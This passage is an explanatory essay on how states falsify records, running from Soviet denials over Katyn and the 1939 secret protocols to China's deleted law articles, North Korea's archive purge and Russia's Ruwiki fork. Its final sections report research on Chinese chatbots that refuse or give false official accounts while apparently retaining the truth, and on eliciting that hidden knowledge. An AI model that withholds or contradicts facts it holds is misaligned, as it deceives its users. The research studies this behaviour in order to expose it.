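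Fischer writes that Khrushchev refused, for reasons that remain unclear. Russia's chief archivist, quoted in the Kyiv Post, instead described the memo as a report that the files had already been destroyed. The text contains only a proposal, so it doesn't show whether anyone later carried it out. The memo survived, and historians still use its exact count of the dead.

The party kept the memo and the 1940 order in a sealed packet. Wasilewski describes a note in the margin of the Politburo's minutes, which shows that on March 4, 1970, somebody removed the two pages with the Katyn decision from the minutes and put them in the packet. Gregory's chapter lists later readers of the packet, including Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who read it in April 1981.

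Most secret Soviet papers on the subject nevertheless repeated the lie. *Note, Yu. Andropov, V. Kuznetsov, and K. Katushev to the CPSU* (1976), a secret note to the Politburo's members, called Katyn a crime of the German fascists. The attached memo, *The Katyn Affair (A Brief Memo)* (1976), now in the University of Maryland's digital archive, retold the story of the three camps and the road work. A spy who stole these papers in 1976 might have taken them as proof that Soviet leaders believed the Burdenko report. Only the few officials who could open the packet could read the true account.

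### The transport records

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and in 1987 agreed to a joint commission of Soviet and Polish historians on forbidden subjects. The commission made no progress on Katyn because its Soviet members had no authority to question the official account. By March 1989 Gorbachev's advisers were warning that further delay would damage relations with Poland, and suggested that it might be wise "to say what really happened."

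According to Gregory's chapter, two officials passed the secret file between departments on April 18, 1989. Four days later, Sukharev, Kryuchkov and colleagues (1989) wrote to the party leadership about some 12,000 of the missing officers. They said the officers' fate was "not yet known" and cited Polish and Western publications on where they might have died. Vladimir Kryuchkov was from the KGB, which had already counted the dead for Khrushchev.

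Soviet historians had no access to the sealed packet, so they used more routine records. In 1990 Natalia Lebedeva, Valentina Parsadanova and Yuri Zoria gained access to files in two state archives, according to Przystanek Historia's *Stosunek współczesnych Rosjan do Zbrodni Katyńskiej*. They did not see the March 1940 order, but they found daily records of prisoner transports, bans on the prisoners' incoming and outgoing mail, and lists of men who had "departed" from the camps. The officials who hid the order had evidently not removed all the paperwork created by moving thousands of people by train. The mail bans explained why the families' letters had gone unanswered.

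The historians intended to publish that summer. A memo to Gorbachev in February 1990 conceded that nobody would still believe that the archives contained nothing, and recommended blaming Beria and his deputy, Vsevolod Merkulov. On April 13, 1990, exactly 47 years after the German announcement, the state news agency TASS admitted Soviet responsibility, expressed regret, and called the massacre "one of the most heinous crimes of Stalinism" (The Moscow Times, *On This Day*, 2019). But the documents Gorbachev gave the Polish president left out the order Stalin had signed, so the killings looked like the work of the secret police alone.

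A Russian commission opened the packet in September 1992, and the country's chief archivist handed copies to the Polish president, Lech Wałęsa, on October 14. President Boris Yeltsin, who was feuding with Gorbachev, had a motive for the release. Yeltsin's spokesman said that Gorbachev had received documents on the massacre in April 1989 and kept silent, according to The Moscow Times' *Gorbachev Tied to Massacre Cover-Up*.

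### A protocol with no original

Denying the secret protocols took far less work than the Katyn story, because the Soviet government only had to say that the documents didn't exist and didn't have to invent witnesses or camps. On August 23, 1939, Molotov and the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, signed a public treaty in which their countries promised not to attack each other, and a secret protocol that divided Eastern Europe between them. The protocol's text, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Secret Protocol* (1939), leaves open whether a Polish state should continue to exist, and ends by requiring both sides to keep it "strictly secret." Another treaty that September, with further secret protocols, settled the details.

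In 1943 Allied bombing forced the German foreign ministry to move its archives out of Berlin, and Ribbentrop ordered staff to film the most important papers. A ministry employee, Karl von Loesch, later buried the films in boxes, and in May 1945 he gave them to a British officer. The films included the secret protocols, which the US State Department published in 1948 in the collection *Nazi-Soviet Relations*.

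Soviet officials replied that a film was not an original. Valentin Falin, who later helped draft the warnings to Gorbachev about Katyn, told a press conference that nobody had ever found an original of the protocol. *The Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact* (2025) acknowledges that this was technically correct, because the Allies had not found the German original among the captured records. A West German government spokesman said in June 1989 that Nazi officials had destroyed it at the end of the war. The Soviet government challenged others to produce an original, but only it could do so, because the only other one was in Moscow.

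The film was always unlikely to be a forgery. The Germans publicized their Katyn evidence within weeks, but an official buried this film and the Nazi government never used it. The text of the protocols also matched what Germany and the Soviet Union later did in Poland and the Baltic states.

The Soviet claim that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the union willingly in 1940 still depended on the denial. By 1988, independence movements there were demanding the truth. That autumn Gorbachev asked the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, whether his country had a copy of the protocols, according to Deseret News' *Secret Soviet Pact With Nazi Germany Found on Microfilm*. The Soviet parliament set up a commission on the pact on June 2, 1989, with Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev as chairman. Its members quarreled, and Lindpere writes in *Molotov-Ribbentrop Pact* (2009), a history of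 the commission, that Yakovlev had lost control by August.

The commission had no original to examine, so it worked much as a historian would. Experts compared the handwriting, photography and wording of the copies with other documents, and the commission checked the protocol against later events. It concluded that the protocol was real, and parliament accepted this conclusion in a resolution of December 24, 1989, which appears in *Text of the Soviet acknowledgment of the existence of secret agreements* (2023). Scholars could have made most of these comparisons at any time since 1948, but Baltic deputies now sat in the Soviet parliament and could force it to address the question.

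The Soviet originals of the secret protocols turned up in Communist Party files in 1992. *Nazis Sold Lithuania to Soviets in 1939 Deal*, in The Moscow Times, reports that Yakovlev and the historian Dmitry Volkogonov presented them at a press conference and said the pact had three secret protocols, not one.

Neither admission persuaded everyone. In 1996 the Russian parliament's bookstore was selling a book that again blamed Germany for Katyn. The German text of the protocols had been on sale since 1948, but no photographs of the Soviet originals were published until a Moscow website posted some on May 31, 2019, according to Goble (2019).

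## Digital archives in China, North Korea and Russia

The German films of the 1939 protocols survived because a ministry employee could bury them in boxes. Someone who reads an article in an online archive usually has no copy to preserve. The text is on the publisher's server, and the publisher can change it before the next reader sees it.

Altering a centrally stored archive takes much less work than altering a printed encyclopedia. To replace Beria with the Bering Sea, the encyclopedia's publisher had to print new pages, mail them to subscribers and hope that they would cut out the old ones with a razor blade. The owner of a database can change the text for every reader at once without telling anyone. The owner can also hide the original, restore it if the policy changes, or show different versions to different people.

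Keeping records on a server also has disadvantages for a falsifier. Outsiders can copy a public website without entering the country, and a computer can compare a million pages, which no owner of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* could have done. China, North Korea and Russia have each altered digital records in a different way, and in all three cases someone found the changes by comparing versions.

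### The missing law articles

Glenn Tiffert, a historian of Chinese law, discovered gaps in China's digital archives by accident. According to Graeme Smith, a China researcher at the Australian National University, Tiffert was about to throw away his paper copies of journal articles from the 1950s because his library paid for databases that were supposed to include them. He checked the databases first, on a hunch, and found that some of the articles were missing.

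Tiffert then compared the printed issues of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, the two leading Chinese law journals of the 1950s, with the online versions. He found that the same 63 articles were missing from both databases that carried the journals, and published the results in the *American Historical Review* in 2019 as *Peering down the Memory Hole*. History News Network's *China's Cover-Up*, an extract from an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, names the databases as the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), which has ties to Tsinghua University, and the government-sponsored National Social Sciences Database. Both had previously offered the missing articles for a long time, so careless scanning can't explain their absence.

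The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal research, writes that the 63 missing articles made up more than 8% of the articles the two journals published from 1956 through 1958, and 11% of the pages. (beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base* gives the years as 1957 to 1959, but the other accounts agree on the earlier dates.) The missing articles were therefore about a third longer than average, which makes sense because many were lead articles. Pomfret (2017) reported in *China's odious manipulation of history is infecting the West* that the censors removed every lead article from several issues.

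Chinese politics reversed suddenly during those three years. In 1956 Mao Zedong began encouraging people to criticize the party's shortcomings, and Chinese jurists debated whether courts should be independent and whether the law should presume a defendant innocent. They also debated the "heritability of law," meaning whether a socialist state could keep legal rules from the society it had replaced. In 1957 the party turned on its critics and labeled more than half a million people "rightists." The journals then published denunciations of the people who held these ideas instead of debates about them.

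Tiffert found that the censors almost always removed articles by scholars who had been influenced by Western ideas and later fell out with the party. The most heavily censored was Yang Zhaolong, a legal expert who received a twelve-year prison sentence. Certain phrases also seemed to lead to removal, including "rule of law" and "rightist elements." Accusers used the second phrase for their victims, so the censors apparently removed some of the denunciations too. They had good reason to, because a denunciation reveals that someone made the argument it attacks.

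The censors could mislead readers by removing articles, without writing anything false. Even if every article still online is exactly as the journal printed it, a reader who goes through them all will wrongly conclude that hardly anyone in the new China argued for independent courts.

### Page numbers and a program

The censors also removed the missing articles from the online tables of contents, where their absence would have been most obvious. But in one of the databases, a careful reader could still notice that an issue skipped a range of pages. The other database didn't display page numbers. Smith reports that many of the missing articles were among the journals' most cited, so footnotes in other works must still refer to them.

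Tiffert has written that digital censors can work by "leaving behind no discernible trace or loose ends." This seems slightly too pessimistic, because in his own case the deletions left a gap in the page numbers. But he could tell from the gap only that something was missing, and he needed the paper issues to find out what.

He also wrote a program to select articles for removal, and reported a 95% success rate at picking the ones the censors had removed. The significance of that figure depends on how he measured success. The censors kept about 92% of the articles, so a program that removed nothing would agree with them 92% of the time. If the program found 95% of the removed articles without flagging many others, it did very well. Even then, the result would show that censors could automate the selection, but not that the Chinese censors had done so. Automation matters mainly because it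 would save work. Soviet censors took years to decide that a tea-growing manual should be removed, whereas a program can recheck a whole library each time the list of forbidden phrases changes.

Other journals were affected besides the two law journals. Tiffert found that *Studies in Law* was missing 87% of its pages from 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system. *People's Judicature*, the official publication of the courts, was missing entire issues. Another historian, Timothy Cheek, noticed cuts within articles by the scholar Yu Jianrong. Such cuts are probably harder to spot than a missing article, because the title, the author's name and most of the text are still there.

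Nobody outside the system seems to know when the 63 articles disappeared, so it's impossible to say how long the falsification lasted before someone noticed. Pomfret wrote about Tiffert's finding in August 2017, about sixty years after the journals printed the articles, but the deletion may have been recent.

A Western publisher's deletions in the same month came to light much faster. Cambridge University Press blocked access in China to 315 articles and reviews from *The China Quarterly* after Chinese officials threatened to cut off all of its journals. Subscribers elsewhere could still read everything, academics protested, and the publisher restored the material within days of announcing the block. Springer Nature, a larger publisher, restricted more than 1,000 of its publications in China and defended this as a condition of doing business there.

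A database owner can also restrict access, which stops researchers from comparing an altered archive with the original to show that it has changed. Tiffert (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that whole categories of cases had disappeared from China's public database of court judgments, and that CNKI was about to suspend full-text downloads of dissertations, patents, statistics and conference proceedings. Tiffert speculated that the authorities had noticed foreign researchers using such databases to document censorship and the transfer of military technology. The stated reason for the suspension was a government audit, and access had reportedly returned by April 2024.

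### North Korea's missing news

North Korea executed Jang Song Thaek on December 12, 2013, four days after his arrest. Jang was the uncle of Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, and outsiders widely considered him the country's second most powerful man. The state then edited or deleted hundreds of articles on its websites that mentioned him, the technology site TahawulTech reported. One was a November 6 story about Jang meeting a Japanese wrestler, which carried his last official photograph. After that, a search for his name on the Korean Central News Agency (KCNA) website found only one article, "Traitor Jang Song Thaek Executed," according to Stars and Stripes.

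Within a few days the state removed almost everything else too. SBS's *N. Korea news websites erase articles* reports the deletion of about 35,000 articles from KCNA's website, another 65,000 in Spanish, English, Chinese and Japanese, and about 20,000 from *Rodong Sinmun*, the ruling party's newspaper. *North Korea News Site Purges 95% of Digital Archive* (2013) reports that only seven KCNA articles from before October 1 remained. According to NK News, an American website that covers North Korea and first reported the deletion, the few remaining articles were about Kim Jong Un. The 95% figure may be a little high, because Jones (2013), in *North Korea is deleting history*, puts KCNA's total at about 39,000 Korean-language articles, and 35,000 is about 90% of that.

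These counts came mostly from Frank Feinstein, an analyst who tracked North Korean media for NK News. North Korea blocked search engines from automatically archiving its official sites, so Feinstein had built his own archive. The block was evidently incomplete, because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves copies of web pages, had captured KCNA's list of articles in March 2013. The list ran to 2,006 pages with ten articles on each, so the site had once offered about 20,000 articles, even if nobody had saved the articles themselves. Business Insider noted that a mirror site in Japan still seemed to have KCNA's archive. Feinstein thought that Japanese and South Korean intelligence agencies probably had their own copies.

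Jang disappeared from film as well. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean Leaders Rewrite History At Their Own Will* describes editors cutting scenes in which he appeared and removing photographs that showed his face. South Korea's news agency, Yonhap, found that he was missing from a repeat broadcast of a documentary. Cutting a scene is much easier than painting a staircase over a cosmonaut, because the editor doesn't have to invent a background. But anyone who had recorded the first broadcast could find the cut by comparing the two versions.

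It is unclear why the state deleted 35,000 articles to remove one man. It may have been the safest way to be thorough, since Jang had been prominent for years and his name or his allies' names could have been almost anywhere in the archive. Deleting everything also avoids gaps that would reveal which articles were the problem, though such a large deletion is easy to notice. At the time it wasn't clear whether the deletion was permanent, and the outside counts can't distinguish a purge from a badly timed rebuilding of the websites. *North Korea's Jang Song-thaek erased from web archives*, in The Irish Times, describes selective edits just before the deletion. That account and the simultaneous loss of the *Rodong Sinmun* archive make a coincidence unlikely.

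Radio Free Asia notes that people abroad could read these websites but North Koreans did not know about the changes. The state was removing Jang from the one set of records that foreigners were watching, even as it told the world that it had executed a traitor who had held some of the country's highest posts. Nobody who read the announcement could have believed that he never existed. Perhaps the officials who ran the websites were applying a domestic rule about purged people, much as Glavlit's censors had. The North Korean officials had done something similar to Lee Young Ho, a military chief who fell from power in 2012.

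### Russia copies Wikipedia

The Russian government, by contrast, wanted to change an encyclopedia hosted on servers it did not control. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's internet regulator demanded that Wikipedia remove entries on subjects such as the occupation of Bucha and the bombing of Mariupol. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American organization that runs Wikipedia, appears to have ignored these demands and refused to pay the resulting fines, according to Kolomychenko (2026) in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as "Undesirable?"*. Early in the war, users also noticed many edits from internet addresses belonging to Russian state agencies. But other users can undo such edits, and Wikipedia keeps a public history of every page.

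In May 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, the director of a Russian organization that supported Wikipedia's volunteers, announced a rival called Ruwiki. One of the volunteers told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that Ruwiki would censor itself to avoid breaking Russian law. Anton Gorelkin, a member of parliament from the ruling party, welcomed the project. Ruwiki began as a fork, a copy that separate editors then develop, and included all 1.9 million articles of Russian Wikipedia. According to The Bell's *Russia invests in a homemade Wikipedia*, the authorities wanted to block the original but couldn't while it was so popular, so the copy first had to attract an audience.

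A fork is an unusual form of state rewriting because the falsifier starts with a complete, accurate copy and leaves the original online. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) could therefore look for every change, which would have been impossible with a Soviet encyclopedia. They searched Ruwiki for the page titles that Russian Wikipedia had as of June 2023.

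The researchers compared each page that Ruwiki had changed with the last version it shared with Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers had kept editing after the copy was made, so comparing the two current versions would have attributed some of their changes to Ruwiki. Both sites run on the same software, which numbers every saved version of a page, and Ruwiki had kept Wikipedia's numbers when it copied the pages. If the latest Ruwiki version also appeared in Wikipedia's history of that page, Ruwiki's editors hadn't changed it.

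Of 1,925,452 pages, 17,745 (0.92%) were unavailable on Ruwiki and 33,664 (1.75%) had been changed by its editors. Almost half of the changed pages differed only in tags, references, pictures or formatting. Ruwiki's editors had concentrated on widely read pages. The changed pages received 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, about nine times as many per page as the rest. They also tended to be controversial, since Wikipedia's editors had reversed each other's edits on them almost twice as often as on other pages.

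Trokhymovych and colleagues then sorted the changes by subject, using a language model to summarize and classify them.

| Type of change | Share of classified pages |
|---|---|
| Moving territory from Ukraine to Russia | 24.2% |
| Updating templates and other page data | 18.2% |
| Cultural labels, such as age ratings | 11.8% |
| Wording about the war | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that told editors to take care | 10.4% |
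| Descriptions of sanctions | 8.2% |
| Legal tags on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The percentages are approximate. The model first put 22% of the changes in categories that didn't fit. A correction reduced this to 8%, but the same model made the correction and judged the result. The broad picture is still clear enough. About 44% of the changes were about territory, wording or sanctions related to the war, while many others were harmless. For example, an editor changed the broadcast time in an article on a television quiz show from Sundays to weekends.

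The Ruwiki edits were most frequent during working hours, with 53% made on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 universal time, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Ruwiki may have used paid staff. More of its editors may also have lived in one time zone, whereas many of Wikipedia's Russian-speaking volunteers live abroad.

### Whether the Ruwiki articles agree with each other

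The edits about territory affected the most other claims. Ruwiki changed the location of Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia." The articles on every nearby village, road and nature reserve then need the same change, along with new administrative districts and page categories.

The editors evidently tried to do this in bulk. They added 621 pages to a category for villages of the "Donetsk People's Republic," the Russian name for an occupied part of eastern Ukraine, and removed 920 pages from the category "Temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine." The sources they deleted most often were Ukrainian government websites, and the ones they added most often belonged to the Russian government or the occupation authorities, so a reader who checked the new footnotes would find support for the new text.

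Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of the pages connected with both Ukraine and Russia. The other 22.5% are a place to look for contradictions, although many of them may not have contained anything that Russian law prohibits. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared each page with its original, not with the pages it links to, so their figures don't show whether Ruwiki places a village and its district in the same country. They also left out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch, and their data end in September 2023, about three months after the launch.

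The sanctions edits needed much less upkeep. The Wikipedia article on Vladimir Samokish attributed the international sanctions against him to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's article omits the reason and says only that he is on the sanctions lists of the European Union, the United States, Britain and other countries. That statement is true and conflicts with nothing else in the encyclopedia.

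Three years after its launch, Ruwiki still has a much smaller audience than Russian Wikipedia, the site it copied. In August 2026 the newspaper Kommersant interviewed Medeyko about Ruwiki's use of artificial intelligence, its work with the Russian technology company Yandex, and the growth of its audience to 13 million users. Russian Wikipedia has about 45 million monthly users in Russia, and Kolomychenko concludes that the government has failed to develop a viable alternative. Medeyko has also planned since 2023 to have developers train language models on Ruwiki, which would put its edits into the models' training data.

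The Russian government may block Wikipedia. On August 28, 2026, users across Russia lost access to the site overnight, though The Moscow Times' *Access Restored to Wikipedia in Russia After Overnight Outage* (2026) reported that it was back later that day. On November 19, prosecutors said they had warned the Wikimedia Foundation that Russia could declare it an "undesirable organization." Editing Wikipedia, donating to it or sharing a link could then lead to criminal charges.

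If Russia blocked the original Wikipedia, Russians could still read it through a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from. But Wikipedia bars editing through VPNs to keep out vandals, so it would lose its editors inside Russia. Kolomychenko thinks this is why the Kremlin hasn't blocked it so far. After a block, fewer people with direct knowledge of Russia could correct or update the text.

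### Who still has a copy

Each of these discoveries depended on a surviving copy. Tiffert relied on printed journals, Feinstein on a private archive, and the study of Ruwiki on Wikipedia. Ruwiki's page histories also contained many of the original texts, but without Wikipedia nobody could have confirmed which versions were original.

The chance that at least one copy survives depends heavily on how many copies there are. If each of *N* copies independently has a probability *q* of escaping the falsifier, the chance that none escapes is (1 − *q*)^*N*, the same formula as for a censor's missed corrections.

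Suppose that each owner of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had a one in 10,000 chance of ignoring the letter about Beria. Of 300,000 copies, about 30 would still contain the article, and the chance that none would is roughly one in ten trillion. Now suppose that twenty foreign libraries have a Chinese law journal from the 1950s and each has a 90% chance of discarding it. The chance that all twenty discard it is about 12%.

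The real risk for the journals is probably higher, because the libraries' decisions aren't independent. They are short of space and money, and they all have the same reason to think they no longer need the paper copies, since the articles are online. Tushnet notes that few complete sets of the two journals exist outside China, and that libraries often store the fragile volumes off-site. Smith advises librarians to pause before pulping old Chinese journals, since theirs may be the only copies left.

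Scanning the paper copies would help, but copyright discourages it. American law protects these foreign journals for 95 years after publication, so the articles from 1956 to 1958 will remain under copyright into the 2050s. The Chinese rights owner could stop a library from publishing the missing articles, either by choice or under government pressure. Tushnet argues that American courts would probably allow an archive of censored articles as fair use, an exception to copyright, but universities that want to attract Chinese students may prefer not to test this in court.

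Material that has existed only online has no paper copy. A speaker in the Current Affairs interview *Who Will Save the Internet From Disappearing?* says the web "does not have an inherent archiving mechanism" and calls this a "fatal flaw." The main remedy is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which visits websites and saves dated copies of their pages. In October 2025 the Internet Archive announced that it had saved one trillion pages.

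The Wayback Machine's access to new pages has become less secure, however. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been using the archive to collect Reddit's text without paying. By early 2026 several large news publishers were restricting the archive for similar reasons. These companies are protecting their income, not hiding a purge, but the effect on later researchers is much the same as that of North Korea's block, because only a site's owner will have a complete record of its past content.

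The Wayback Machine is also centralized and shares some of the weaknesses of the databases it helps to check. When hackers attacked the Internet Archive in October 2024, the whole collection went offline for several days.

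## Chatbots made to follow a line: Chinese open-weight models and Grok

A chatbot writes each answer when asked, so it has no pages for a library to save, and a government that wants it to keep to an official account has to influence its answers in advance. China has tried this on a large scale by holding companies responsible for what their models write. The companies filter the training text and train the models to avoid or deflect certain questions.

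Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba (which makes Qwen), DeepSeek and MiniMax, also publish model weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. The download doesn't include filters on the company's website, so censorship in a downloaded copy almost certainly comes from training. The company also can't change or recall that copy. Researchers can question it thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which they couldn't do with a Soviet archive.

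### What the rules require of a company

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's rules for generative AI as an extension of its internet censorship, in which companies police their own platforms and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices the companies. The main regulation on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

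A national standard in force since November 1, 2025 sets procedures and numerical requirements for meeting these duties. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 types of risk, from copyright infringement to inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft it.

A company must first randomly sample each source of training text, and it may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." After collecting the text, it samples again, then filters everything that remains with keywords, automatic classifiers and human spot checks. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's output as one of its main measures of quality, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that human reviewers have approved. At least 90% of the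 finished model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks.

An appendix, which the standard marks as reference material, describes the lists and test questions that a company should prepare.

| List | Minimum size | Updated at least | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 | weekly | |
| Questions that test the model's output | 2,000 | monthly | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | monthly | 95% or more refused |
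| Questions the model should answer | 500 | monthly | 5% or fewer refused |

Glavlit usually revised its secret list once a year. The Chinese keyword lists change much more often, and each company compiles its own, so two companies may well censor different things.

The requirement in the last row of the table makes censorship harder. The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs," so a company can't train its model to refuse everything about Chinese politics. This limits the use of refusal, the chatbot's version of deletion, which requires the least upkeep. The standard doesn't tell anyone to write falsehoods, and it asks companies to reduce errors. But an accurate answer to a sensitive question might fail one test and a refusal another, while a bland or false answer could pass both.

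The filters also leave a lot of unacceptable text in the training data. Under the appendix, training text passes the automated check if 98% of the sampled items are acceptable, so a collection of a billion documents could pass with 20 million unacceptable ones. Most of these probably have nothing to do with politics, since the risks include pornography and defamation. But companies are also allowed to use foreign text if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, so a Chinese model has probably processed many accurate accounts of the events it later avoids.

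It is hard to tell how strictly officials enforce all this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the Standardization Administration of China document, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But the regulator does check, and Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign in which the company BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and others got better at blocking political content. In September 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had "tightened review of training and output content." The 2026 campaign's stated targets were false information, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors, and Xinhua gave no political examples.

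### State media in the training text

Official positions can also enter a model without censorship, because state media publish a great deal, usually for free. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state outlets in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but labeled them separately from outlets whose editors answer to a government.

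State media made up only about 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones, because those languages have so much other text online. The share was much higher in smaller languages, including 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. China heavily censors discussion of how Uyghurs are treated in Xinjiang. A bit more than half of the Uyghur state-media pages came from outlets the researchers listed as government-controlled, but the list includes Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, so the figure doesn't show how much of the text came from Beijing.

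In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives

0.36% × 39% ≈ 0.14% in 2013

0.19% × 93% ≈ 0.18% in 2025

so controlled outlets' share of all English pages grew only slightly. The independent broadcasters' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this change to publishers that blocked web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. The 93% also depends on how one classifies outlets, since the researchers applied 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

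Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, which gives state media another way to influence them. When the researchers supplied a model with a country's state media, its answers about territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

FineWeb shows what is available on the web, but Chinese companies may train on quite different data. A model trained mainly on the Chinese web might also never have learned about some events, because decades of censorship have removed most mentions of them. To show that a company trained its model to withhold a fact, researchers have to rule out that the model never learned it.

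### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

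Gaps in the Chinese web probably didn't cause most of this, because the Chinese models would then have done much better in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was far smaller than that between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so it can't be entirely due to weaker technology or cautious customers. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 regulation took effect. But its academic origins could explain its lower refusal rate equally well, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that the regulation caused the refusals.

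They also counted answers that missed the key facts completely. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%, though BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong.

The wrong answers ranged from omissions to fabrications. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law," without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. Another, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, disputed that he was one. A third answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat this answer as censorship because it keeps the reader from the facts, but it may have been an ordinary error. Most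 of the models they tested dated from 2023, when chatbots often invented biographies, and a competent falsifier would not choose a claim so easy to disprove.

Western models also avoid some subjects. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Models in all three groups refused to answer or selectively left out information, mostly on subjects that mattered to the provider's audience at home. Each model usually did one or the other. The study's measure doesn't distinguish a company's own caution from a government's order, so we can't tell from it how much of this is state censorship.

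### Ninety questions for Qwen

A refusal reveals little about whether a model still holds the accurate version. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether Chinese open-weight models do. Most earlier research on lying by language models used models that the experimenters had trained to lie, whose lies might be easier to detect than a commercial product's. The Chinese models had been trained by others, for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

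The researchers started with 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement, the Dalai Lama and COVID, and had a language model write 80 questions on each. They put all 960 questions to Qwen3-32B five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 as test questions.

To build a list of facts for scoring the answers, the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, an American model from OpenAI, each question 20 times. They split its answers into separate claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by a Google model. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question. The researchers then used the same Google model to judge whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact, and to give the answer an honesty score from 0 to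 100. The table shows the results for two Qwen3 models of different sizes and for GPT-4.1-mini.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average honesty score | 43 | 17 | 94 |
| Reference facts mentioned per answer | 45% | 14% | 82% |
| Answers that contradicted at least one fact | 37% | 45% | 4% |
| Refusals | 6% | 18% | 0% |

The Qwen models contradicted themselves as well as the reference facts. For example, the larger model usually gave a false account of how government policies had affected the Uyghurs, but occasionally gave an accurate one. An outsider could therefore discover the problem by repeating the question, without a surviving copy to check the answers against.

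However, asking a question ten times and believing the more common version was a poor way to learn the truth. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers to each question, the larger model contradicted 22% of the facts more often than it stated them. The figure was 44% for the smaller model.

### Getting the accurate version out

The researchers then tried several ways of getting more accurate answers. The most effective were changing the form of the request, showing the model examples of earlier factual answers, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts.

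The larger Qwen model's honesty score rose from 43 to 66 when it was given the examples. The smaller model improved most with fine-tuning, which raised the share of facts it stated more often than it contradicted, over ten answers, from 26% to 73%. In some outputs, the larger model gave both an accurate account and the false official one, and labeled the false one as the answer a censored model would give. This is strong evidence that the model retained the truth.

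Larger and more recent models responded the same way. The researchers tried two methods that didn't change any weights, and the table shows the better result for each model.

| | Honesty score before | After | Answers with a contradicted fact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15 | 83 | 38% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 27 | 75 | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 76 | 44% | 14% |

The reference model contradicted its own facts in 4% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to that rate. But no method removed all the false answers from any model. Instructing the models to be honest helped much less, raising the larger Qwen3 model's score from 43 to 52 and the smaller one's from 17 to 20.

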